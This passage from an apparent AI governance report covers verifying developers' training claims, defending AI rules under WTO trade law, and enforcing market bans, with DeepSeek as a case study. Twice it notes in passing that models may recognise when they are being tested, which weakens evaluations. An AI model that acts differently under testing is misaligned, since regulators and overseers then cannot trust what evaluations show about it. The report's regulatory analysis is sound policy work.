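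The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving every step of a 100-day run on the same equipment would take more than 270 years.

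*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that a different design could avoid most of this cost. The developer would commit to its data, architecture and starting parameters, then publish hashes of intermediate results during training. Network taps would supply independent records. An auditor would challenge the developer to prove randomly chosen parts of the work rather than every step.

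They estimate that this system, which nobody has built yet, would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a working demonstration is about three years away. The design doesn't yet cover training across several data centres, reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. These are large omissions because many leading models use at least one of these methods.

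| Method | Size of model tested | Measured cost | What the checker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation tests (Choi and colleagues) | Up to 1 billion parameters | As little as 1.3% of training compute | Data, code and saved models |
| Signed log (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | The log |
| Exact repetition on any hardware (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.6 billion | About five times normal training | Everything |
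| Proof of a fine-tuning step (Xia and colleagues) | 3 to 13 billion | About 1,000 times the step | A proof |
| Proof of a test result (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations on a short text | The score and a proof |

### Showing that no other run took place

Even if a regulator could perfectly verify one training run, it would learn nothing about the developer's other runs. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish checking declared work from looking for undeclared work. To look for undeclared work, the regulator has to account for all the computing in known data centres and establish that there are no hidden ones.

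Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which provide ten million chip-days in 100 days. It declares six million for training and three million for answering customers, leaving one million unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the unexplained chip-days are enough for about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, more than three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Idle chips and failed experiments might explain the gap, so a regulator would need quite precise records to rule out an undeclared model.

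*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a way to show that a data centre isn't training an advanced model. The method relies on the paper's claim that the work of answering customers splits naturally into separate compartments but training an advanced model does not, presumably because the chips have to keep exchanging updates. The check is meant to protect confidential information, but it covers only data centres that the regulator knows about.

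Technical devices can't find a data centre that nobody has declared. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum version of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's design, does not address this problem, which it treats as mainly political. Governments may be able to use satellite images, electricity records and intelligence. An ordinary AI regulator would have to rely on the company's signed list of every data centre and cloud account it uses, check the list against the company's audited spending, and give its staff a safe way to report anything missing. A training run on rented computers could still go undetected if another company paid for it.

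### Which methods suit which duties

| Method | Testable results | Records | Conduct | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | Names who is responsible for a false claim | Same | Same, including claims about other runs | Ready |
| Documents | Show results the developer reported | Good if a third party kept them or the developer sealed them early | Show plans and some past actions | Ready |
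| Tests of the model | Direct evidence, if the model doesn't recognise the test | Little | Almost none | Ready; secret-preserving proofs are experimental |
| Independent auditor | Can repeat tests | Can compare originals | Samples security and routine procedures | Ready for security; limited for AI safety |
| Reports from staff | Can reveal rigged tests | Can reveal false or missing records | Often the best source on hidden decisions | Ready, but weak protection abroad |
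| Inspection on site | Can watch a test | Can examine originals | Good for the day of the visit | Ready where the host state agrees |
| Data centre and chip records | Can help identify the model tested | Strong evidence of computing power | Can expose some undeclared runs | Billing records ready; taps and secure logs need development |
| Repeating part of the training | Can confirm which model a run produced | Strong for data and settings | Little on theft or containment | Works on small models and fine-tuning |
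| Mathematical proof | Can prove a score | Could prove data and computing power without revealing the data | Little on theft or containment | Too expensive for full training of large models |

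## Designing the measure to survive trade law

Even if a regulator can check Northfield's evidence, it may have to defend asking for it. Canada, the fictional developer's home state, could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the rule is an unlawful barrier to trade. Only governments can bring such cases, so Northfield would have to persuade the Canadian government to bring one. A panel, usually of three experts, would decide which WTO agreement applies, whether the rule breaks it, and whether an exception excuses the breach. A legislator can work through the same questions while drafting the rule.

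### Is an imported model a good, a service or neither?

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. The main GATT obligations apply to all goods, but several of the main GATS obligations apply only to services that a state has agreed to open to foreign competition.

*Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of World Trade*, argues that treating generative AI in general as goods is "legally and strategically untenable", and it analyses national AI rules mainly as regulation of services. This makes sense for remote access. When a resident sends a question to a server in Canada, customs officers have nothing to classify, and the customer is paying for computing work done anew for each request. Governments also have a strategic reason to prefer this view, because classifying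 models as goods would give exporters rights that governments granted without AI in mind.

GATS distinguishes four ways of supplying a service: across a border, to a customer who travels abroad, through a local branch, or by sending staff. eTrade for all's *Why AI is the new frontier global trade must learn to cross* points out that AI could fall under several of these and that a state's obligations may differ between them. Remote access to a model is closest to supply across a border, but selling through a local subsidiary probably counts as supply through a local branch.

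Downloads are harder to classify. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets a file to keep, much like software on a disc, which counts as a good. But nothing physical crosses the border, and governments have disagreed since the 1990s about whether downloaded software, films and books are goods.

A model stored inside a car or a toy is part of a good, so GATT applies. If the toy sends a child's questions to a server abroad, the toy is still a good, but the answers are probably a service, which GATS covers. The WTO's Appellate Body held in a 1997 dispute over the EU's banana imports that one rule can fall under both agreements. A rule for all three routes should therefore satisfy both.

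A state might instead argue that neither agreement covers AI. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) concede the point is debatable because governments have made no specific commitments on AI. But they assume that trade law does apply, citing a 2009 case about China's commitment to open its market for distributing sound recordings. China argued that the commitment covered only physical recordings such as discs, but the Appellate Body held that it also covered distribution over the internet. A state that has opened its market for computer services should expect a panel to reason the same way about AI.

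### Equal treatment and market access

Both agreements contain two duties not to discriminate, which Garg (2026), in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*, treats as central to the WTO system. Most-favoured-nation treatment requires a state to treat all its trading partners equally, and national treatment requires it to treat imports no worse than domestic products.

| Duty | If the model is a good | If the model is a service |
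|---|---|---|
| Most-favoured-nation treatment | Always applies | Applies unless the state listed an exemption |
| National treatment | Always applies | Applies only where the state made a commitment |
| No bans or quotas | Applies to all imports | Applies only where the state committed to market access |

Many WTO members, including the EU and the United States, have made commitments on computer services. A legislator should read the state's list of commitments before drafting, because if it has a gap, two of the three duties might not apply to remote access.

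The non-discrimination duties protect only "like" products and services. Panels compare what products are made of, what people use them for, how customers see them and how customs officers classify them. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the Appellate Body held that a product's danger to health can also make it unlike a safer substitute. A model that cannot explain how to make a pathogen may therefore be unlike one that can. But two models that behave identically are probably alike, even if only one developer encrypted its model's parameters. A state that treats them differently would probably need an exception.

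A rule can also discriminate without mentioning nationality. Suppose a state regulates models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its own developers never use more than 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Every regulated model would be foreign. A panel would ask whether the rule put imports at a competitive disadvantage, and would usually consider the state's reasons only when deciding whether an exception applied.

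For goods, the event that triggers an obligation also matters. Magnaghi explains in *The CBAM Regulation and US BCA proposals* that panels treat a charge as a border measure if importing the product triggers it, and as an internal one if selling or using the product within the country does. Similarly, GATT generally forbids import bans but allows sales rules that treat foreign and domestic products equally. This is another reason to regulate the placing of models on the market, wherever they were trained.

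Market-access commitments for services prohibit limits such as a maximum number of suppliers or transactions. A rule that admits every developer with good enough evidence sets no maximum, so it probably complies. But if officials approved hardly anyone, the exporting state could argue that they were running a quota.

### Does the technical-barriers agreement apply?

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) adds duties for technical regulations on goods. A state must not restrict trade more than necessary, must generally base its rules on international standards where suitable ones exist, and must consider accepting foreign rules that achieve the same aims. The agreement does not cover services, so it probably doesn't apply to remote access.

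The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade defines a technical regulation as a mandatory document that sets out product characteristics or "their related processes and production methods". Lawyers disagree about what "related" covers. A duty to filter training data probably qualifies because it changes what the model can do. A duty to guard the model's parameters may not qualify, because it doesn't change the product. The Appellate Body left the question open in the seals case described below.

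The TBT Agreement's definition of a technical regulation also includes labelling requirements that apply to a production method. On that basis, the Appellate Body treated the US conditions for labelling tuna "dolphin-safe" as a technical regulation, although they concerned fishing methods. A rule about which AI products may carry a "safely trained" label could therefore fall under the agreement even if a rule setting the same conditions for sale did not.

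According to *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024), governments already report AI rules to the WTO's TBT committee. A state unsure whether the TBT Agreement applies should report its draft too, since this takes little effort and lets others object while the text can still change. Basing the rule on international standards is harder. By August 2024, the main international committee on AI standards had published 31 standards and was working on 36 more, but a standard on AI terminology, for example, would hardly help an inspector decide whether a laboratory is secure.

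### The exceptions

A rule that breaches GATT or GATS can still be lawful. Both agreements excuse measures necessary to protect life, health or public morals, and GATS adds public order. GATT also excuses some measures to conserve natural resources. The state has to prove that its rule serves one of these purposes, and it must not apply the rule in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably, or use it to disguise protectionism. In the three cases below, the states went wrong mainly in how they applied their rules, not in their aims.

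### *US–Shrimp*

Shrimp nets can drown sea turtles, so American law required domestic shrimp boats to fit a device that lets turtles escape. A 1989 law banned shrimp imports from countries without a comparable programme. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained about the ban.

In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that the law served to conserve turtles, even though it concerned fishing methods abroad. It noted that the turtles migrate and that some swim in American waters. But it ruled against the United States because of how officials applied the law. They required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme, and rejected shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boat that caught it had used the device. They had negotiated seriously with some countries but not with the complainants. They also gave some countries three years to comply and others only four months. Countries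 that were refused certification received no hearing or formal reasons.

The United States kept the law but changed its guidelines to accept any comparably effective programme, and tried to negotiate with the complainants. Malaysia complained again and lost in 2001. The Appellate Body held that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement.

The shrimp case is the most encouraging precedent for training-stage requirements, because the rule concerned conduct abroad that left no trace in the shrimp. An AI rule should likewise specify the protection a developer must achieve and let the developer prove that another method works equally well. A state also has a clearer connection to a model its residents use than to an unreleased one in a foreign laboratory.

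### *US–Gambling*

Companies in Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean state, took bets from Americans over the internet, which several US federal laws prohibited. The United States had opened its market for "other recreational services", but said it had never meant to include gambling.

In 2005 the Appellate Body held that the commitment included gambling and that a complete ban on remote supply amounted to a quota of zero. It accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals and public order, because remote gambling made fraud, money laundering and betting by children easier. The defence still failed because another American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States could not show that its ban also applied to them.

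An AI rule would have the same weakness if it required evidence from foreign developers but exempted a domestic laboratory with equally dangerous models. This is most likely to happen through exemptions for national champions, defence contractors or university spin-offs.

### *EC–Seal Products*

In 2009 the EU banned the sale of most seal products because many Europeans found the way hunters killed seals cruel. It exempted products from hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities. Nearly all products from Greenland qualified, but most from Canada and Norway did not, and those two countries complained.

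In 2014 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that moral concern about animal welfare could justify the EU's ban on seal products. It still ruled against the EU because of the ban's exception for products from indigenous hunts. Those hunts can also cause suffering, and the EU had not shown how the exception fitted the ban's aim. The conditions for the exception were vague, and the EU had done less to help Canadian Inuit use it than to help those in Greenland. The EU later tightened the exception and approved a Canadian body to certify Inuit products.

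The ruling suggests that a state could defend an AI rule on moral grounds even if it cannot measure the harm. But the state must be able to justify its exemptions by the danger it wants to reduce, and it must give foreign developers a realistic way to use them. An exemption for weak models meets that test more easily than one for small companies.

### Proving that a rule is necessary

Trager and colleagues describe the necessity test that panels apply to most of these exceptions. A panel weighs how important the state's aim is, how much the rule contributes to it and how much the rule restricts trade. It then asks whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. The complaining state usually has to propose the alternative. The defending state can reply that the alternative would not provide the level of protection it has chosen, or would be too difficult to carry out.

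Preventing deaths from biological weapons is an aim of the highest importance, but it is harder to show how much a particular document contributes to it. Panels do not require regulators to quantify that contribution. In 2007, the Appellate Body accepted well-supported reasoning that Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres would reduce the waste tyres in which disease-carrying mosquitoes breed.

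The legislator should therefore prepare a justification for each duty. If the rule requires every developer to filter its training data in a particular way, Canada could propose testing the finished model for dangerous knowledge instead. The regulating state could answer that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, but it would have a better case if the law also accepted good results from several kinds of test. Testing a model does not show whether its parameters are well guarded, so requiring an inspector's report is easier to defend. But requiring monthly inspections might fail if yearly visits and sealed access logs gave the same protection.

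### The security exception

GATT and GATS also let a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances, such as dealings in nuclear material, supplies for the armed forces, and war or another "emergency in international relations". Governments have nonetheless often claimed that this wording leaves the decision entirely to them.

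In 2019 a WTO panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency in international relations existed. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory, and it won because its relations with Ukraine had broken down after 2014. In 2022 another panel rejected the American defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, finding that worldwide overcapacity in steel was not such an emergency. The United States appealed.

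By this standard, a general fear of advanced AI would probably not be enough. A state might succeed if it blocked models from a country that was at war with it, or whose government was using AI to attack its power grid. Relying on the exception to regulate developers in friendly countries would be risky.

### The disputes over CBAM

Russia has brought a WTO case against CBAM that could clarify how far a state can charge for conduct abroad. Russia asked for consultations on 12 May 2025 (Climate Litigation Database), but the EU refused to hold them, and in July 2026 it objected to Russia's first request for a panel. A second request succeeds automatically (dpa-AFX, *WTO prüft Russlands Vorwürfe gegen EU-Handelsregeln*, 2026), and the WTO set up the panel on 25 September. Thailand and 17 other countries and economies reserved the right to take part as third parties (bangkokbiznews, *‘รัสเซีย’เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน‘ยุโรป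 ’ WTOสั่งสอบ‘CBAM–ระบบ ETS’*, 2026).

Interfax's *Russia request WTO panel to adjudicate carbon border adjustment mechanism dispute* (2026) reports that Russia's claims include both kinds of discrimination, charges above the EU's agreed tariff limits, unlawful import restrictions and a lack of transparency. Russia also complains that CBAM affects its producers' sales in other countries, because the charge covers emissions along the whole production chain. A developer could make a similar complaint about a rule on distilled models, since the rule could make another company's product harder to sell if it was distilled from the developer's model.

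In another claim, Russia calls the free emission permits that the EU gives its own industries a prohibited export subsidy, because exports can help a sector qualify for them. As Garg explains, a sector qualifies if an indicator that combines its trade with its emissions exceeds 0.2. Suppose a sector's exports and imports each equal 20% of the European market, and it emits 0.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide per euro of value added. The indicator is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the sector qualifies. Without the exports, the indicator would be 0.12 and the sector would not qualify. The EU could reply that a sector with no exports would also qualify if its imports were high enough.

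*EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (EEAS, 2026) describes CBAM as an environmental measure designed to be even-handed. The EU also says it has suspended its WTO obligations to Russia because of the war in Ukraine. If the panel accepted the suspension on security grounds, it might say little about CBAM itself. *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia's request* (EUROMETAL, 2026) reports that the EU still says it wants an objective assessment and will take part, but will deal only with the panel and not with Russia.

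India has objected in WTO discussions that CBAM ignores the principle that richer countries should do more about climate change. Johari (2026), in *Carbon Borders Without Differentiation*, argues that the default values and verification requirements burden producers in developing countries most. The climate think tank Sandbag (2026) reports that India has also agreed to technical cooperation with the EU on CBAM as part of their trade talks.

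Magnaghi argues that several features of CBAM breach the duties not to discriminate, and that they could also fail the test for fair application unless the EU takes account of poorer countries' circumstances. One such feature is the credit for foreign climate policy, which counts only carbon prices. A country that achieved the same emissions cuts by regulating its factories would earn no credit, which resembles the original American position on shrimp. An AI rule that recognised only one method of securing a laboratory would have the same flaw.

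If the panel rules on these points, its reasoning about default values would bear directly on the proposal to presume that an undocumented model lacks safeguards. Until then, such a presumption is more likely to survive a trade challenge if it is based on the likely danger, gives developers a practical way to rebut it, and applies to domestic developers too.

### Trade clauses on source code

Some trade agreements prohibit a state from making a program's sale conditional on disclosure of its source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write. Governments adopted these clauses mainly to stop each other from forcing foreign companies to hand over their technology, but the clauses could also obstruct a regulator that wants to inspect a developer's training code.

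Trade agreements differ in when they let regulators examine source code. CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, protects mass-market software but not software used for critical infrastructure. It has no specific exception for safety inspections, so a regulator might have to rely on the general exceptions and prove that it needs to see the code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada also protects algorithms, but lets a regulator or court require code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action if the code is protected from unauthorised disclosure. The EU's agreement with New Zealand allows regulators and conformity assessors to examine code before or after sale to check that the software complies with the law.

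These clauses might not cover a model's parameters, because they are numbers produced by training rather than instructions written by a person. The training program is clearly source code. Most of the evidence in Northfield's declaration, such as cloud bills, test results and an inspector's report, is neither parameters nor source code, but the code for its data filter would count as source code.

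A routine demand for every developer's training code would be the hardest requirement to reconcile with these clauses. The legislator could instead make submitting the code optional, and let officials order access to it only for a stated investigation, in a locked room at the developer's site.

### The case that AI trade restrictions are lawful

In an appendix on trade law, Trager and colleagues conclude that import and export controls that enforce international AI standards are "prima facie" compatible with WTO rules. They rely on the exceptions for life, health and security, and describe the controls as legitimate technical barriers. Under their proposal, an international body would certify countries that meet the standards.

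Trade law leaves room for safety rules, but a panel would probably find that an import ban breached GATT or a market-access commitment. The state would then have to prove its defence. The result would depend on the design of the controls, and panels have not applied the necessity test consistently. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade does not cover services and may not cover duties about laboratory security.

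Certifying countries rather than companies creates a more serious problem, because even the most careful developer would lose access to other markets if its country failed certification. The same thing happened to boats that used turtle devices in uncertified countries, and it counted heavily against the United States. The proposal would also block goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, such as a chair that a model helped design. Banning the chair seems unlikely to reduce the risk from the model.

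The security exception helps less than the appendix implies. The appendix quotes the words that leave the decision to each state, but it does not discuss the panel rulings that limit when a state can use the exception.

According to the appendix, the controls would probably pass the necessity test, partly because they would follow internationally agreed standards. A state acting alone would have no such standards to cite. It could still win, but would have to justify its own requirements in much more detail.

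### Two drafts

Suppose the legislator is choosing between two texts. The first bans any model whose developer is based in Country X or Country Y. The second requires evidence of safe training for every model above a threshold, including domestic ones, and accepts any safeguard that gives equivalent protection. The table applies to a state that has opened its market for the relevant services.

| Question | Ban on models from X and Y | Evidence duty for every model |
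|---|---|---|
| Does it treat trading partners equally? | No | Yes in its wording, though its effects may differ |
| Does it treat foreign and domestic models equally? | No | Yes in its wording, though domestic developers may find it easier |
| Does it limit market access? | Yes, like the ban on remote gambling | Probably not |
| Is it necessary for safety? | Hard to prove, because the evidence duty restricts trade less | Plausible if every item of evidence helps to reduce a risk |
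| Can the state apply it fairly? | No, because it excludes careful developers too | Yes, with equivalence, reasons and appeals |
| Would the security exception help? | Yes, in a war or similar emergency | The state should not need it |

The ban is also a poor safety rule, because a careless laboratory in Country Z could keep selling. If the worry is that X and Y refuse inspections, the law should make inspection a condition for everyone. X and Y could still refuse, and their developers could then offer other evidence.

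Developers in a country with strict secrecy laws might be unable to meet the evidence duty, and their government could call that discrimination in effect. Accepting a report from an auditor in that country would help. So would letting foreign companies become approved verifiers on the same terms as domestic ones, as CBAM does.

Recognising another state's rules as equivalent can also create problems under GATS. If the regulating state makes such an arrangement with Japan, for example, it must give Canada a chance to negotiate one or to show that Canada's rules deserve the same recognition. Officials should publish their criteria before the first deal, so they can explain why one country qualified and another didn't.

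A requirement for a local representative needs careful wording, because the CPTPP generally prohibits a state from making foreign companies open an office before they can supply services from abroad. A duty to name a local agent to receive letters from the regulator is easier to defend than a duty to rent premises and hire staff.

The law should give all countries the same time to comply. If officials reject evidence, they should give written reasons and allow an appeal. Northfield could then submit an unfamiliar security system, learn why if officials rejected it, and try again. Canada would also find it hard to argue that the state was simply protecting its own developers. This draft would probably survive a challenge, although no one can be certain until a panel has considered a rule of this kind.

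### What a ruling is worth without an appeal court

The WTO cannot repeal a law or award damages for past losses. A losing state gets time to change its rule. If it doesn't, the winner can ask permission to retaliate, for instance by raising tariffs. After the gambling case, an arbitrator let Antigua suspend obligations worth $21 million a year, including protection of American intellectual property. That was too little to make the United States open its market to Antigua's gambling companies.

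The system has been weaker still since December 2019, when the Appellate Body was left with too few judges to hear a case. All seven seats are now vacant. On 24 November 2026 the United States blocked, for the 102nd time, a proposal to start filling them, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Colombia made the proposal on behalf of 132 members. The United States argues that the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to, and counts 56 examples.

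A losing state can therefore stop a ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear appeals. The United States did this in February 2026 after losing a case about its clean-energy tax credits (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026). The EU, which campaigns to restore the Appellate Body, did the same in September 2025 over duties on Indonesian biodiesel (Bahamas Trade Info, *EU appeals dispute panel report regarding duties on imports of biodiesel*, 2025). Russia's economy ministry has already accused the EU of protectionism should it appeal "into the void" over CBAM (Interfax, 2025).

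Some members, including the EU, China and Canada, have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals instead, but the United States has not. China or Canada could therefore get a final ruling against an EU rule on AI, while a panel ruling in favor of the United States might never bind the EU.

Even a binding ruling can take years to have an effect. The EU lost cases brought by Indonesia and Malaysia over its limits on palm-oil biofuels, another measure that targets how a product is made. In March 2026 Indonesia asked for permission to retaliate, according to EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the special DSB meeting, 19 March 2026* (2026). The Commission adopted changes in April, but the European Parliament objected to them in July.

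A non-binding report can still help the winner negotiate. China and Türkiye have postponed a decision on a July 2026 report about electric vehicles while they look for a settlement. A report against the regulating state would also give the exporting state a better public excuse for political retaliation, and it would embarrass the regulating state if it wanted others to copy its rule.

Regional and bilateral trade agreements often have their own tribunals, and the losing party generally can't block a ruling by appealing to the WTO. A state that considers only the WTO could therefore overlook a source-code clause that its trading partner can enforce.

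## Keeping non-compliant models off the market

Suppose Northfield can't show that it guarded its model, and the regulator refuses to allow the model on the market. Residents can still use the model through Northfield's servers. The refusal has no effect until somebody cuts off the connection, the payments or the supply of copies.

### Who can receive an order

| Recipient | What the order can require | Use it stops | Use that continues |
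|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Block local users or pay a fine | Nearly all remote use, if the developer obeys | Downloaded copies; everything, if it ignores the order |
| Banks and card companies | Stop payments to the developer | Most paid use | Free use |
| App stores | Remove the app from the local store | New installations on phones | Installed apps and the website |
| Internet providers | Block the website and the app's servers | Most casual use | Use through a connection that hides the user's location |
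| Cloud providers | Stop offering the model | Business use through those providers | Copies on a company's own computers |
| Websites that host models | Remove the file or refuse local downloads | Casual downloads | Existing copies and other websites |
| Business users | Stop using the model, including inside products | Most open commercial use | Private use and secret use by staff |
| Public buyers | Stop buying the model and remove it | Government use | Everyone else's use |

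A developer's local income usually gives the regulator the most power over it. The developer in the worked example earned $4 billion a year from sales in the regulating state, so it would probably block local users rather than risk losing that money to fines or seizure. A developer that gives its chatbot away and owns nothing in the state has much less to lose.

App stores are a convenient place to enforce the rules because Apple and Google run the main ones and both have subsidiaries in many countries. Orders to these two companies can therefore stop most new installations of an app, though they don't affect the app's website.

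An order to the developer can also miss businesses that get the model from somebody else. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, and within two weeks Microsoft and Amazon were offering it from their own data centres. Microsoft also banned its own employees from using DeepSeek that year, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). Microsoft's two decisions are consistent if the worry is about sending data to China, because a copy in an American data centre need not send any there. A worry about how DeepSeek had trained R1 would apply to the hosted copy too.

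### DeepSeek in Italy

On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how its chatbot handled personal data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, that it had removed its app from Italian stores, and that EU data protection law did not apply to it.

In its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali rejected this reply because DeepSeek was plainly offering its service to people in Italy. It ordered the company to stop processing their data immediately. Its grounds included an inadequate privacy policy, storage of data in China without the required safeguards, and the lack of a representative in the EU. The order did not mention how DeepSeek had trained the model.

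The app was already gone from both stores, but the website and existing accounts still worked. Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* explains that the authority wrote to an association of internet providers about the violation but had no legal power to make the providers block the service. Italian law provides for such blocks against pirated football broadcasts and illegal betting, but not against breaches of privacy. The authority told Longo that without a power to block, "it becomes impossible to enforce our measures".

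An AI law can include the power to block non-compliant services from the start. But blocking can also cut off lawful services that share the same servers, and users can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which can make them appear to be in another country.

DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, AGCM, which investigated how the company warned users about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots sometimes make. AGCM accepted commitments from DeepSeek and closed the case without finding an infringement. According to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*, DeepSeek agreed to put prominent warnings in Italian on its website and chat pages and to invest in reducing hallucinations. If it broke these promises, AGCM could reopen the case and fine it up to about $11.6 million. DeepSeek had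 earlier denied entering the Italian market, so translating its warnings for Italians was a concession, but translation costs far less than changing how it trains models.

### Germany and South Korea

In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German stores, stop transferring users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for those transfers (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). DeepSeek, which had no establishment in the EU, did not comply. The Commissioner then turned to the app stores, notifying Apple and Google in June that the app was illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

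The notice required the companies to review the app promptly, but left them to decide whether to block it. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this makes app stores judge complicated data protection disputes, and that an app could count as illegal in one EU country and lawful in another. The objection would be stronger for a training-stage requirement, because Apple can read a privacy policy but cannot know whether a laboratory in Hangzhou contained its tests. The regulator should decide whether to block an app and send the stores a binding order.

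South Korea got quicker results by negotiating. Fortune (2025) reported that its privacy commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service while it made improvements, and the company agreed. The apps were removed from Korean app stores on 15 February 2025. According to Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025), people who had already installed the app or used DeepSeek on a computer could keep using it. About 1.2 million Koreans had used it on their phones in one week of January, so the suspension limited growth more than it reduced existing use.

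The commission later found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to Volcano, a subsidiary of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that the commission told DeepSeek to delete the prompts and appoint a representative in South Korea. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek had published a Korean privacy policy and let users opt out of having their data used for training. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that officials had not yet confirmed that DeepSeek had deleted the prompts.

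The Korean case suggests that a foreign developer with no local office may still change its service to get back into app stores. DeepSeek had a reason to cooperate because it was the country's second most popular AI service, after ChatGPT. But the changes took little work and the company could make them after training, whereas it could not have gone back and filtered R1's training data in two months.

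None of these measures stopped people from downloading R1's parameters. Data protection law gave the authorities little reason to object, because someone who runs the model on their own computer sends no data to DeepSeek. A training-stage requirement would cover every copy, including those in Microsoft's data centres, so a regulator would have to give orders to many more companies to enforce it.

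### American restrictions and usage figures

US restrictions on DeepSeek have mainly applied to government use. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes one state's early order, which covered government devices, contractors using state equipment, and anyone on the state's wireless networks. A federal law passed in December 2025 targeted its use in national security systems.

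The Department of Homeland Security extended the restrictions to civilian federal agencies in an order dated 24 July 2026, which the government published in October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, unless they obtain an exception. The department gave as its reasons that Chinese authorities might get users' data and that the software might contain malware or other security flaws, but it did not cite unsafe training.

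The order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's technology, but agencies may not know which products those are. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, describes tracing them as a major challenge and notes that the order does not affect private computers or personal use. An agency could require suppliers to declare which models their products contain and which models those were derived from, as on the ancestry line of the sample declaration.

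It is hard to tell how much these restrictions have reduced use. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba, but that few people used it in Europe or North America. ClickOrlando reports that DeepSeek was often popular where it was the default chatbot on Chinese phones, and in countries with limited access to American services. Europeans had ChatGPT and many other choices, so they might have ignored DeepSeek even without restrictions.

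The figures are also unlikely to include somebody running R1 on a private server, or a customer-service chatbot whose users don't know which model it contains. Microsoft (2026) measures AI use with anonymised data from its own products, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population.

### Models that anyone can download

A regulator cannot recall the copies of a published model, so it has to act through the websites that host the model, cloud providers and the businesses that use it.

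The copies are hard to find because a hosting website can identify exact copies by their hash, but not versions that somebody has fine-tuned or compressed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that the hosting site Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, and that many users were making new versions of existing ones. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio can run compressed models on a home computer, where no cloud company sees the activity. A regulator would therefore need hosting websites to record which model each version came from, and would still miss any version whose maker lied about its origin.

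Few countries have rules ready for keeping non-compliant models off the market. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements on an indicator that combines data governance, supply-chain security and oversight of open-source models.

#### The argument that restrictions backfire

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models can reduce oversight more than it reduces the danger. If people lose access through a well-known cloud provider, they may turn to informal channels, foreign services or copies on their own machines. The state then learns less about what they are doing. Countries without the computing power to train their own models would also become more dependent on foreign companies.

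As evidence of hidden use, Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner. In it, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that staff used prohibited AI tools. This shows that some staff break workplace bans, but an organisation counts towards the 69% even if only one employee did so or it had only suspicions. The survey also concerned public AI tools in general, so it can't show that banning a particular open-weight model would make its users harder to monitor.

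The best reply is that businesses can't easily hide a model they depend on. A bank that uses one to assess loans has contracts, engineers, auditors and a regulator, and it would risk a great deal to save a little money on software. A company that sells a product containing the model also has to answer customers who ask what is inside. Gomes accepts part of this, since the paper makes businesses liable for deploying modified models and platforms liable for hosting unapproved ones.

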